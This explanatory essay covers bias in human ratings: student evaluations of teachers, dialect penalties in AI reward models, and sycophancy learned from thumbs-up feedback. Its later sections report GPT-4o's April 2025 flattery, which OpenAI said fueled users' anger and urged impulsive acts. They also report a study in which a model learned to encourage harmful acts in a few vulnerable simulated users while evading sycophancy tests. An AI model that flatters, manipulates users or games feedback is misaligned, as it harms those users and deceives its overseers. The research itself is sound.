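The findings about household jobs suggest a problem with how AI developers collect ratings, although the studies didn't test this. A rater who compares two AI answers has only two options, as with thumbs up or down, but can't call both answers good. When the answers are nearly equal, the rater has to make the kind of fine distinction that the thumbs scale removed, and may fall back on a dislike of the writer's dialect or a liking for flattery.

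Suppose two answers are equally accurate and useful, but a third of raters slightly dislike the style of answer B. Those raters all choose A. The rest see no difference and split evenly, so another third of the total also choose A. A wins 67% of comparisons, and the reward model's best-fitting score for A is about 0.7 higher than for B. If the same raters had judged whether each answer was good or bad, they might have approved of both, giving them the same score.

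Rating each answer separately would have a serious drawback. Developers of a strong model often need to choose between two acceptable answers, and if raters approve of 95% of them, developers learn little about how to improve the model. They could recover some detail by asking raters several yes-or-no questions, as existing rubrics do, such as whether an answer is correct, covers the whole question and follows the user's instructions. This works less well for tone or tact, because it is hard to write criteria for them that don't depend on the rater's taste. It also wouldn't stop a user from sincerely giving a flattering answer a thumbs up.

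Developers could keep side-by-side comparisons and let raters say that neither answer is better. They could also ask how strong each preference is, as Anthropic's early interface did, and give slight preferences less weight in training. The lower weight would reduce the influence of a faint dislike without developers having to identify the raters who hold it. It would also discount some useful judgments, because a careful rater who notices a small improvement in accuracy may mark that as a slight preference too.

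## Student ratings of teachers checked against results

Researchers could not tell from the home-services platform's records whether white and non-white workers did equally good work, so they had to test that separately. Universities often have better records, because students in many large courses rate their teachers near the end of the course and then take the same final exam, whoever taught them. The exam results give researchers a measure of teaching that does not depend on whether the students liked the teacher.

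Suppose students rate the women teaching in a department 3.9 out of 5 on average and the men 4.1. The gap alone does not prove bias, because the men may have taught better or had easier courses. Randomly assigning students to teachers of the same course removes course and student differences, but the men could still be better teachers. If the women's and men's students then do equally well on an anonymously marked exam, better teaching becomes a much less likely explanation. Any remaining rating gap is evidence of bias, though not proof, because a teacher can do valuable things that an exam doesn't measure.

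Ratings can also be biased when male and female teachers receive the same average. If the women's students learned more, the equal averages would hide a penalty against the women.

### One teacher under two names

MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt (2015), in *What's in a Name*, tried to hold the teaching constant. Students in a five-week online course in North Carolina dealt with their instructors only by email and on discussion boards. The professor assigned students to groups at random. Two assistant instructors, a man and a woman, each taught one group under their own name and another under their colleague's. They returned work at the same times and used the same grading rubrics.

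Students gave the instructor they believed to be a man an average of 4.24 out of 5, and the one they believed to be a woman 3.70. When the ratings were grouped by the instructor's actual gender, the man averaged 3.92 and the woman 4.07. Students rated the supposed man 4.35 for promptness and the supposed woman 3.55, although both had posted grades equally fast.

The experiment had only 43 students, in groups of eight to 12. The difference met the usual standard of statistical significance on just three of the 12 questions the researchers analyzed, and they accepted a looser standard for some of the others. According to NC State (2014), MacNell's university, the researchers considered the study a pilot.

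Uttl and Violo (2021), in *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers*, traced most of the gap to three students who believed their instructor was a woman and gave the lowest mark on all or nearly all questions. Without these students, the gap shrinks from 0.54 points to about 0.13, and no single question shows a significant difference.

Uttl and Violo also state that the overall gap was never significant, giving a p-value of 0.128. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the name made no difference. They seem to have misread the original table, where 0.128 is the share of the variation in ratings that the name explained. The published averages imply a p-value of about 0.06, and Boring, Ottoboni and Stark got 0.12 when they re-analysed the data with a different test, but neither figure is strong evidence that the name affected ratings.

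Dropping the three students is also questionable. Their ratings are what we would expect if bias made a few people furious with a woman for something they would forgive in a man. In the earlier Uber example, 5% of passengers caused the driver's whole loss. But the three may have been unhappy students who would have given anyone the lowest marks, in which case random assignment would have put all three in the "female" groups about 9% of the time. The experiment is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

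Khazan and colleagues later ran a similar test with one teaching assistant and two course sections. In *Gender bias in student evaluation of teaching or a mirage?*, Uttl and Violo (2021) also criticized this test for its small sample. Mitchell's *Gender bias in student evaluations* reports strong evidence of bias from identical online courses taught by one man and one woman, but two teachers can differ in many ways besides gender. Lab Manager's *Student Evaluations Show Bias against Female Professors* describes a larger study of nearly 1,200 economics students at five institutions, though they had only seven teachers between them.

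### Equal exam results, unequal ratings

*Gender biases in student evaluations of teaching* (Boring, 2017) provides much better evidence from 20,197 ratings of 359 teachers by first-year students at a French university. The students took compulsory courses in small seminars and had little or no choice of teacher. Nearly all of them submitted ratings, because they could not see their transcripts until they did. Everyone in a course took the same final exam. Examiners marked it anonymously except in one course, where the exam was oral.

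The fall semester averages show the pattern. Students rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 4, and the exam was scored out of 20.

| | Taught by a woman | Taught by a man |
|---|---|---|
| Male students' satisfaction | 3.05 | 3.24 |
| Female students' satisfaction | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| Male students' exam result | 11.90 | 11.89 |
| Female students' exam result | 11.64 | 11.54 |

Boring then compared the ratings each student gave different teachers, adjusting for grades and for the teacher's age, experience and profession. Male students rated male teachers about 0.25 points higher than female teachers in the fall and 0.19 points higher in the spring. Female students rated male teachers 0.11 points higher in the fall, with no clear difference in the spring.

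Students of both sexes rated men higher for leading the class and for relating the subject to current issues. Women did about as well as men on preparation and useful feedback. Boring thinks students were applying stereotypes, which would fit this pattern. The men may also have led discussions better in a way the exam did not reward. Equal exam results make bias the more likely explanation for the gap in overall satisfaction, but they are weaker evidence of bias in the ratings of a skill the exam didn't test.

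*Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations* (Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz, 2019) found a similar result in 19,952 evaluations from Maastricht University in the Netherlands, which assigned students to teachers at random. The teacher's gender affected neither students' grades nor the hours they studied. Male students nevertheless rated female teachers about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than male teachers, and female students rated them slightly lower. The gap was larger in mathematical courses and for junior women. Male students also rated the course materials lower when a woman taught them, although every group used the same materials.

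A university could not remove this bias by adding a fixed bonus to every female teacher's score, because the size of the bias depends on the mix of students. On Boring's fall figures, a female teacher would lose about 0.22 points in a class that was 80% male and 0.14 in one that was 80% female. The right bonus would also depend on the question, since in the spring female students rated female teachers higher than male teachers for preparation.

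Each extra point out of 20 in a student's seminar grade, which the teacher assigned, went with a rating 0.13 to 0.15 points higher, while an extra point on the common exam made almost no difference. Students who learn more may both earn better seminar grades and enjoy the class more, so the correlation doesn't prove that teachers can raise their ratings by grading generously, but it does give them a reason to try. Boring estimates that women would have had to raise their average seminar grade from 13.5 to 14.5 to be rated "excellent" as often as men, and she found no sign that they did.

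### Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

Ratings could be free of gender bias and still measure teaching badly. To test how well they measure it, researchers take a course with many sections, each with its own teacher, and check whether the sections that gave higher ratings also did better on a common exam. They report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if ratings and exam results rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

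For decades, defenders of student ratings relied on a 1981 review by Peter Cohen, who combined 68 studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and student results. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies inflated this figure. Some covered only five course sections, yet Cohen gave them the same weight as much larger ones. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be those that found an implausibly strong relationship by chance.

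When Uttl and colleagues kept only the studies in Cohen's data with at least 30 sections, the correlation fell to 0.27, at which ratings would account for about 7% of the variation in exam results between sections. They then collected all the studies they could find, including newer ones, and found no significant correlation after adjusting for the small-study problem. The largest study, with 190 sections, had a correlation of 0.04.

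The correlation between ratings and results can be near zero even when students are good judges, because the teachers in a course may all be about equally good. Exam results can also mislead. Boring cites a study by Carrell and West in which highly rated professors tended to improve results in the current course, while those whose students did better in later courses tended to get lower ratings. A university that judged teachers only by the final exam could therefore undervalue those who prepare students better for later courses, as the students did.

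Still, these findings give little support for ranking teachers by student ratings. Students may struggle to judge how much they have learned. Uttl and colleagues point to experiments at Cornell University in which students whose work earned Ds or Fs thought it deserved a B or better. Students who have misunderstood the material may not know it when they rate their teacher.

### The Ryerson award

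Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, used student surveys in decisions about promotion and tenure. Its faculty association fought the practice for 15 years, according to Times Higher Education's *'Tide turning' against using student evaluations to rate staff* (2018). In June 2018 the arbitrator William Kaplan settled the dispute. Because he was setting terms for a collective agreement, the professors did not have to prove unlawful discrimination, whereas Thomas Liu did in his suit against Uber.

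The association submitted reports by two experts, Richard Freishtat and Philip Stark. Stark had helped re-analyze the North Carolina experiment and the French data. The UBC Faculty Association's *Student opinion surveys* says the expert evidence was not contradicted, and lists class size, course content and the instructor's accent and apparent age among the influences on ratings. This is a union's account, and if the university had called its own experts, they might have exposed the weakness of the smaller studies. Uttl and Violo did not publish their criticism of the North Carolina experiment until 2021, but the case against using ratings to measure teaching did not depend on that experiment alone.

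According to Goldblatt Partners' *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?* (2018), Kaplan acknowledged that the surveys were easy to run and had an "air of objectivity". But he found them "imperfect at best" as a measure of teaching quality, and biased and unreliable at worst. He thought teaching effectiveness probably could not be measured precisely, but did not accept this as a reason to rely too heavily on a poor measure.

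Toronto Metropolitan University's *Memorandum of Understanding* records his order that the university not use survey results to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. The university also had to replace the numbered answers with letters and strike one question. Letters make it harder to average the answers and to treat a difference of 0.2 points as a difference in skill. StFXAUT's *Student Evaluations* (2018), a bulletin from another faculty union, understates how strict the order is by describing it as letting universities use ratings as one source of evidence on effectiveness, though not the main one.

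Kaplan let the survey stay in use as a source of information about students' educational experience. Both sides had agreed that it could be valuable for this purpose, according to AUNBT's *Student Opinion Surveys* (2019).

### What raters are in a position to judge

Kaplan's award discounts student ratings by limiting what they are used to judge. A student knows whether she could follow the explanations, whether the teacher canceled classes and whether anyone answered her emails, so her opinion counts on those questions. It isn't used to measure whether she would have learned more from another teacher, which she can't know because she took the course only once.

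AI developers could divide their questions in the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug can tell whether the answer was clear and addressed the question, but usually can't tell whether the dosage was right. A developer could use that person's rating for clarity and have a pharmacist check the dosage. A single thumbs up combines the two judgments, so a clear but dangerous answer may receive the same reward as a clear and correct one.

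Developers can also make a comparison like the one with exam results. They could collect pairs of answers that experts judge equally accurate and complete, but that differ in dialect or in how much they praise the user. If raters consistently prefer one style, accuracy can't explain the preference. It might still be reasonable, for example if one style is easier to read, so developers would have to check for such reasons too.

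Asking students only about things they can observe does not remove all bias. Students in the North Carolina experiment could see how promptly their instructor returned work, yet the question about promptness produced the largest gap in ratings. Asking how many days the instructor took to return an assignment leaves less room for a stereotype than asking for an opinion of the instructor's promptness, and the university can check the answer against its own records.

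### The case for keeping student ratings

Students see more of a teacher's work than anyone else. A colleague may sit in on one or two classes, usually with notice, and may never see the teacher humiliate weak students or arrive unprepared. Ratings also give students a say and cost little to collect. MacNell and colleagues call them "valuable feedback" despite their findings. David Robinson, who then headed the Canadian Association of University Teachers, welcomed the Ryerson ruling but told University Affairs that student evaluations still had a place.

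Alternatives to student ratings can also be biased. Colleagues who observe a class know the teacher's gender, and may be friends or rivals. Boring cites research finding that baseball umpires, who are trained to judge the same kind of event thousands of times, judged pitches differently depending on whether the pitcher shared their ethnicity. Anonymously marked exams avoid this problem, but they encourage teachers to concentrate on whatever the exam covers.

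A university that replaced student ratings with visits from colleagues might therefore only swap one group's prejudices for another's, and lose its best source of information about ordinary classes. It would do better to investigate when a teacher gets a run of bad ratings. If students complain that they can't follow a lecturer, someone can watch the lectures and compare the class's exam results with those of other sections before deciding whether the lecturer or the raters are at fault.

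## Reward models that mark down African American English

Researchers can test whether a reward model penalizes a dialect by having it score the same text in that dialect and in standard English. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. A speaker may leave out a verb that standard English requires, as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" If a reward model scores a text lower in African American English than in standard English, the content can't explain the gap, although a clumsy translation might.

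### The same answers in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 popular reward models this way. They used the 1,843 items without computer code from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Software rewrote every prompt and answer in African American English by applying ten grammar rules and then spelling changes that reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had found each grammar rule accurate at least 91.4% of the time. In a separate check of the spelling changes, speakers rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs written by people, most of which consisted of a tweet in the dialect and a standard English rewrite.

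A reward model gets an item right when it scores the better answer higher. All 17 models got fewer items right after the translation, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal in standard English, but to an answer that gave out "1234" in African American English.

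The next test compared the two versions of each answer directly. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium gap and 0.8 a large one. But on the pairs written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two scored neither clearly higher.

Mire and colleagues suspect that the tweets were too unlike the material reward models normally score, since they were social media posts with no prompt. That is a fair objection, but a dialect classifier gave the translated answers an African American English score of only 0.10, up from 0.06 before translation, while dialect texts written by people scored 0.39. Some of the large penalty may therefore be for text that looks like standard English with mistakes. The study is good evidence that small changes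 in grammar and spelling can disrupt reward models' scoring, but weaker evidence that the models penalize the dialect as people write it.

### Is it wrong to answer in standard English?

When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models still scored a standard English answer above one translated into that dialect. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer everyone in standard English.

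Many users who write in African American English may want answers in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Someone who asks about a blood test may find an imitation of their own speech insulting. But a novelist who asks for dialogue between two characters in Atlanta needs the dialect, so penalizing it makes the answers worse. A rater could reasonably mark down dialect in the answer about the blood test but not in the novelist's dialogue. A reward model that has seen few examples of either may not learn the difference.

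### Later studies

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller and less consistent gaps. She had ten reward models score correct answers to reasoning problems, pairing each answer with a standard English version of the problem and an African American English one. Eight models gave different scores depending on the dialect, but the gaps were at most 0.25 standard deviations. Their direction varied by subject, favoring standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning. When she scored single words out of context, those found only in the dialect texts scored higher than those found only in the standard ones, so the models were not simply reacting to dialect vocabulary.

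This test is weaker evidence of how a chatbot will behave, because it changed the prompt and kept the answer the same. Training compares different answers to the same prompt, so if a reward model takes half a point off every answer to a question in dialect, the ranking of those answers doesn't change.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, examined the chatbots themselves, following ten families of open models whose developers had published a version after each stage of training. By the end of training, the models answered almost everyone in standard English. Of the three families tested on request, however, two could still produce African American English at more than half its natural rate.

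The researchers then examined the stage that trains on comparisons. For each request, they took two answers with the same content, one that matched the user's way of writing and one in standard English, and measured how much this stage had raised the probability of each. In all ten families, it treated answers that matched British or Australian spelling more favorably than answers that matched African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Two models can therefore both reply in standard English after learning different preferences, which an audit of their replies would miss.

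This finding needs some caution. Kou and colleagues chose the comparison after registering their plans. Their planned analysis pointed the same way in nine families but gave a clear result in only two. Writing "colour" is also a smaller departure from American English than changing the grammar.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines opinions instead of dialect. It compared seven reward models with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 survey questions. Some models matched the public much better than others, but ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them tended to give a similar order. The models came closest to Southerners with less formal education. Several models also rewarded stereotypes, and prompts that asked for a particular group's view did not correct the bias. The match with Southerners does not show that they rated the training data, because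 a reward model that scores all the options about equally will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided.

### How much comes from raters?

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so it can be biased before it learns from any rater. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle measured how well nine such models, before any training on ratings, predicted matched texts in African American English and standard English. All nine did worse on African American English. On average, they gave each word or word fragment a little over half the probability they gave in standard English.

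Kou and colleagues also found that the ranking of dialects was in place before the rating stage. They measured how much a model's replies differ between two kinds of user, on a scale where 1 means the replies differ as much as the users' own requests do. Before any of the later training, one model scored 0.171 for British spelling and 0.022 for African American English. Raters also had few chances to express a view on dialect, since fewer than 1% of the prompts in two public comparison datasets contained a recognizable one.

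The researchers added comparisons in which the dialect answer won. Up to 20,000 of them had no measurable effect on the model's use of dialect features they didn't cover. With 60,000, a third of all the data and far more than developers normally collect on dialect, the model used more of those features. But it also began to use dialect with people who had written in standard English.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the starting model by training reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then had the models rank one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about love and relationships higher.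 The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing.

When the training set grew to about 100,000 comparisons, the difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared, but those based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their method deliberately preserves part of the starting model.

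These experiments show that raters don't fully determine what a reward model rewards. But the experiments can only detect biases that differ between the starting models. If Llama and Gemma picked up the same prejudice against a dialect from the web, replacing one with the other would not reveal it.

Some other biases more likely come from the comparisons themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models used to judge answers chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time, and traces these preferences to the training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models favor the writing style of certain families of AI models, which also dominate the public comparison data. Even then, human raters may not be responsible. GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train several of the reward models that Mire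 and colleagues tested.

None of these studies separates how much of the dialect penalty comes from raters and how much comes from pretraining. Doing so would require training copies of the same starting model on feedback from raters with known attitudes. Current evidence points more to pretraining and the scarcity of dialect in the comparisons than to raters who consistently vote against it.

### What raters' beliefs predict

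The most direct evidence about raters is older than ChatGPT and concerns toxicity, meaning whether a post is offensive or racist. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, and measured their beliefs with questions from the Modern Racism Scale, which was also used in the thumbs-up experiments.

Raters who scored higher on the belief scale found posts that insulted Black people less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They were slightly more likely to call harmless posts in African American English racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Beliefs did not clearly predict who found these harmless posts offensive, and Black and white raters did not differ on this either.

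In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained swearwords or slurs. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. The paper's abstract presents the link between raters' beliefs and their ratings of the dialect as a main finding, which makes the link sound stronger than it was in the larger group of raters.

A company that wanted fair ratings of dialect could therefore not rely on hiring more Black raters or screening out people with racist beliefs. Screening would help more with ratings of racist content. Sap and colleagues also checked Perspective API, a widely used program that scores toxicity, and found that its scores for posts in African American English agreed more closely with those of raters who believed there was one correct way to use English. They call this check a pilot, and it does not show why the program's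 scores were closer to those raters' scores.

Raters' judgment may also change with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who spend long periods rating distressing material may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. If so, the preference should grow with exposure and be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness. The paper makes five predictions, including these, and describes how to test them, partly by comparing public models and partly with records that only AI companies hold, but it has not tested any of them on real raters. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and it acknowledges that a chatbot might be warm simply because the company designed it that way.

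### How a fifth of raters can decide nearly every answer

A minority of biased raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose two answers are equally good and differ only in dialect. Four-fifths of raters choose at random, and the other fifth always choose standard English. Standard English then wins 60% of all comparisons, 40% by chance and 20% through bias. A reward model that fits these choices scores the standard English answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

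Suppose the chatbot used each dialect half the time before training, and β, the setting that keeps the model near its starting point, is 0.1. The reward gap then multiplies the odds of standard English by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so after training the chatbot uses standard English about 98% of the time. Smaller minorities also have a large effect.

| Raters who always choose standard English | Comparisons standard English wins | Answers in standard English after training |
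|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 10% | 55% | 88% |
| 20% | 60% | 98% |

An average rating, by contrast, falls in proportion to the share of biased customers. If a fifth of customers each take one star off a worker's rating, the average falls by 0.2 stars, and if a tenth do so, it falls by 0.1. Uber needed a cutoff to turn a small drop into a lost job, whereas a low β magnifies a small gap without one.

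Training with a low β magnifies the bias here, not the reward model, whose scores match the raters' choices exactly. Developers set β low so that training will magnify slight preferences, which helps when raters slightly prefer the more accurate answer. The same calculation also magnifies a slight prejudice.

Real chatbots don't start from an even split. If this one had used African American English in one answer out of 50, the same training would reduce that to about one in 2,800. Real answers also differ in quality, and the biased minority of raters can outweigh that difference. Suppose the answer in dialect is slightly better, and 60% of the fair raters choose it. If all the raters were fair, training would raise the share of answers in dialect from 50% to 98%. With a fifth of them biased, the dialect answer wins only 48% of comparisons, and the share falls to 31%.

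These figures describe the ideal result of training and assume that the reward model learns the bias precisely. When dialect appears in fewer than one prompt in a hundred, the model may learn a cruder rule, such as marking down unusual grammar in general.

### One score for raters who disagree

Combining raters who disagree can produce stranger results when there are more than two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single reward model fitted to differing raters ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the probability that raters prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

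Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Win rate against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A to B. If the developer had never included C, A would have won, so the outcome depends partly on which answers the developer compares. Raters can also gain by lying. If A's supporters pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

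The Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the federal aid for students from poorer families. If the information slightly annoys 80% of users, a loss of 1 point each, and is worth 50 points to each of the other 20%, users gain 9.2 points on average. But answers that include it win only 20% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

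The reward model has no information about who made each choice or why. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context. When raters' differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the fitted scores still rank answers correctly by their average value to raters. A prejudice against a dialect doesn't meet that condition, because it affects only the answers in that dialect. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

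Training should not simply give strong feelings more weight. That would help the students who need grants, but raters who hate a dialect may also feel strongly, in which case the dialect would be marked down even more. Deciding whether a strong preference reflects a need or a prejudice requires judging its content, as courts did when they distinguished a nursing-home resident's modesty from her racial aversion.

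The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, the reward model must extrapolate, because most of the answers it scores were never rated. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF researchers have focused almost entirely on making those extrapolations accurate and have given little attention to how to combine ratings from people who disagree.

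### Why more ratings don't remove a shared bias

Collecting more ratings averages out errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that raters share. In the dialect example, a sample of 100 comparisons could by chance show standard English winning about 50% to 70% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to 59% to 61%. The extra data makes the reward model's estimate of the gap between the dialects more precise without bringing it closer to zero, where it should be.

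Raters who work under the same conditions also provide less information than their number suggests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. By the same calculation, adding more people to those five groups could never provide as much information as 50 independent raters. Recruiting from a sixth vendor in another country would help more. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots.

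Recruiting from many vendors would not remove a bias that raters everywhere share. Suppose a fifth of all ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall share of ratings favoring that answer would rise from 50% to 53%, whether or not the raters work together. Training on these ratings with β at 0.1 would take a chatbot from giving the comforting answer half the time to giving it 77% of the time.

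Companies often check raters against one another, which can make the bias worse. If nearly everyone dislikes a dialect, the few who judge it fairly will look careless, and a company that drops raters who disagree with the majority will drop them. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a reward model that gives a range of scores for each answer, which can reveal hidden disagreement among raters but not a bias they all share. Paired texts like those of Mire and colleagues can reveal a shared bias, because they test whether the score changes when the dialect changes but the content stays the same.

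## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the flattery of April 2025

Many raters prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Part of the reward in training had come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

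### What OpenAI changed and what its tests found

Most of what outsiders know about the April update comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two public accounts. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

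OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test checked for it.

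OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the metrics, and it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because such tests, like the new reward, count thumbs up and thumbs down, so a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on them.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to the company, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff had recognized the problem from early usage and feedback, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

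OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try updates early.

### How far OpenAI blamed the thumbs

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second account was more cautious, giving an early assessment that each of the changes may have contributed and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

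*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, reports that OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI's second account is less definite. Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes, which would have been the most direct way to measure the reward's effect.

An added reward could have this effect even if the primary one stayed the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a plain answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. Suppose also that the two answers are equally likely before training, and that β, the setting that keeps the model near its starting point, is 0.1. Trained on the primary reward alone, the model would give the flattering answer 12% of the time. Adding the thumbs reward at a weight of 0.4 would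 cancel out the difference in primary reward and raise this to 50%, and a weight of 0.8 would raise it to 88%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

### An accurate rating of the wrong thing

When a ChatGPT user gives a thumbs-up for being told that her business plan is brilliant, her rating accurately records that she liked the answer when she read it. It wrongs no group, unlike a passenger's one-star rating of a driver because of his race, which can get the driver fired. The mistake is to use her rating as a measure of whether the answer was good for her, much as universities used students' satisfaction to measure how well they had been taught.

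When she likes the answer, she is expressing an immediate preference, which may differ from her considered preference, or what she would want after reflection if she knew the relevant facts. If she later loses her savings because of a fatal flaw in the plan, she will probably wish ChatGPT had pointed it out. A simpler rating scale doesn't solve this problem, because a flattered user sincerely approves of the answer.

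Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both how people rated a sycophantic AI model and how it affected them. In an eight-round chat, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

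Some of these people may have been in the right, since the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. But the effects on judgment were larger in a companion experiment, where 804 people imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people. All three measured what people said they would do, so they don't show how many apologies the flattery prevented. They do suggest that flattering a chatbot's user can also hurt the other person in the quarrel.

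### Raters who had nothing to be flattered about

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human ratings well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive, and then used those features to predict which answer raters chose. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on held-out comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer won. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

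The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated several replies to each. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that convincingly agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

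These human raters were not the people who held the misconception, so the agreeing reply didn't flatter them. Persuasive writing probably fooled them, since they had no internet access to check the facts and the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. A model can therefore learn sycophancy from raters' ignorance as well as from their vanity. Schulman's suggestion to have someone other than the user judge the answer addresses only the vanity.

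### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A conversation can contain clues about how the user will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some of these users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice.

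Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had described these users in the background text as gullible or dependent, but the model learned to target them even without that description. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no change from the original model. An A/B test could easily miss the problem too, because most users would see nothing wrong and the targeted ones would click thumbs up.

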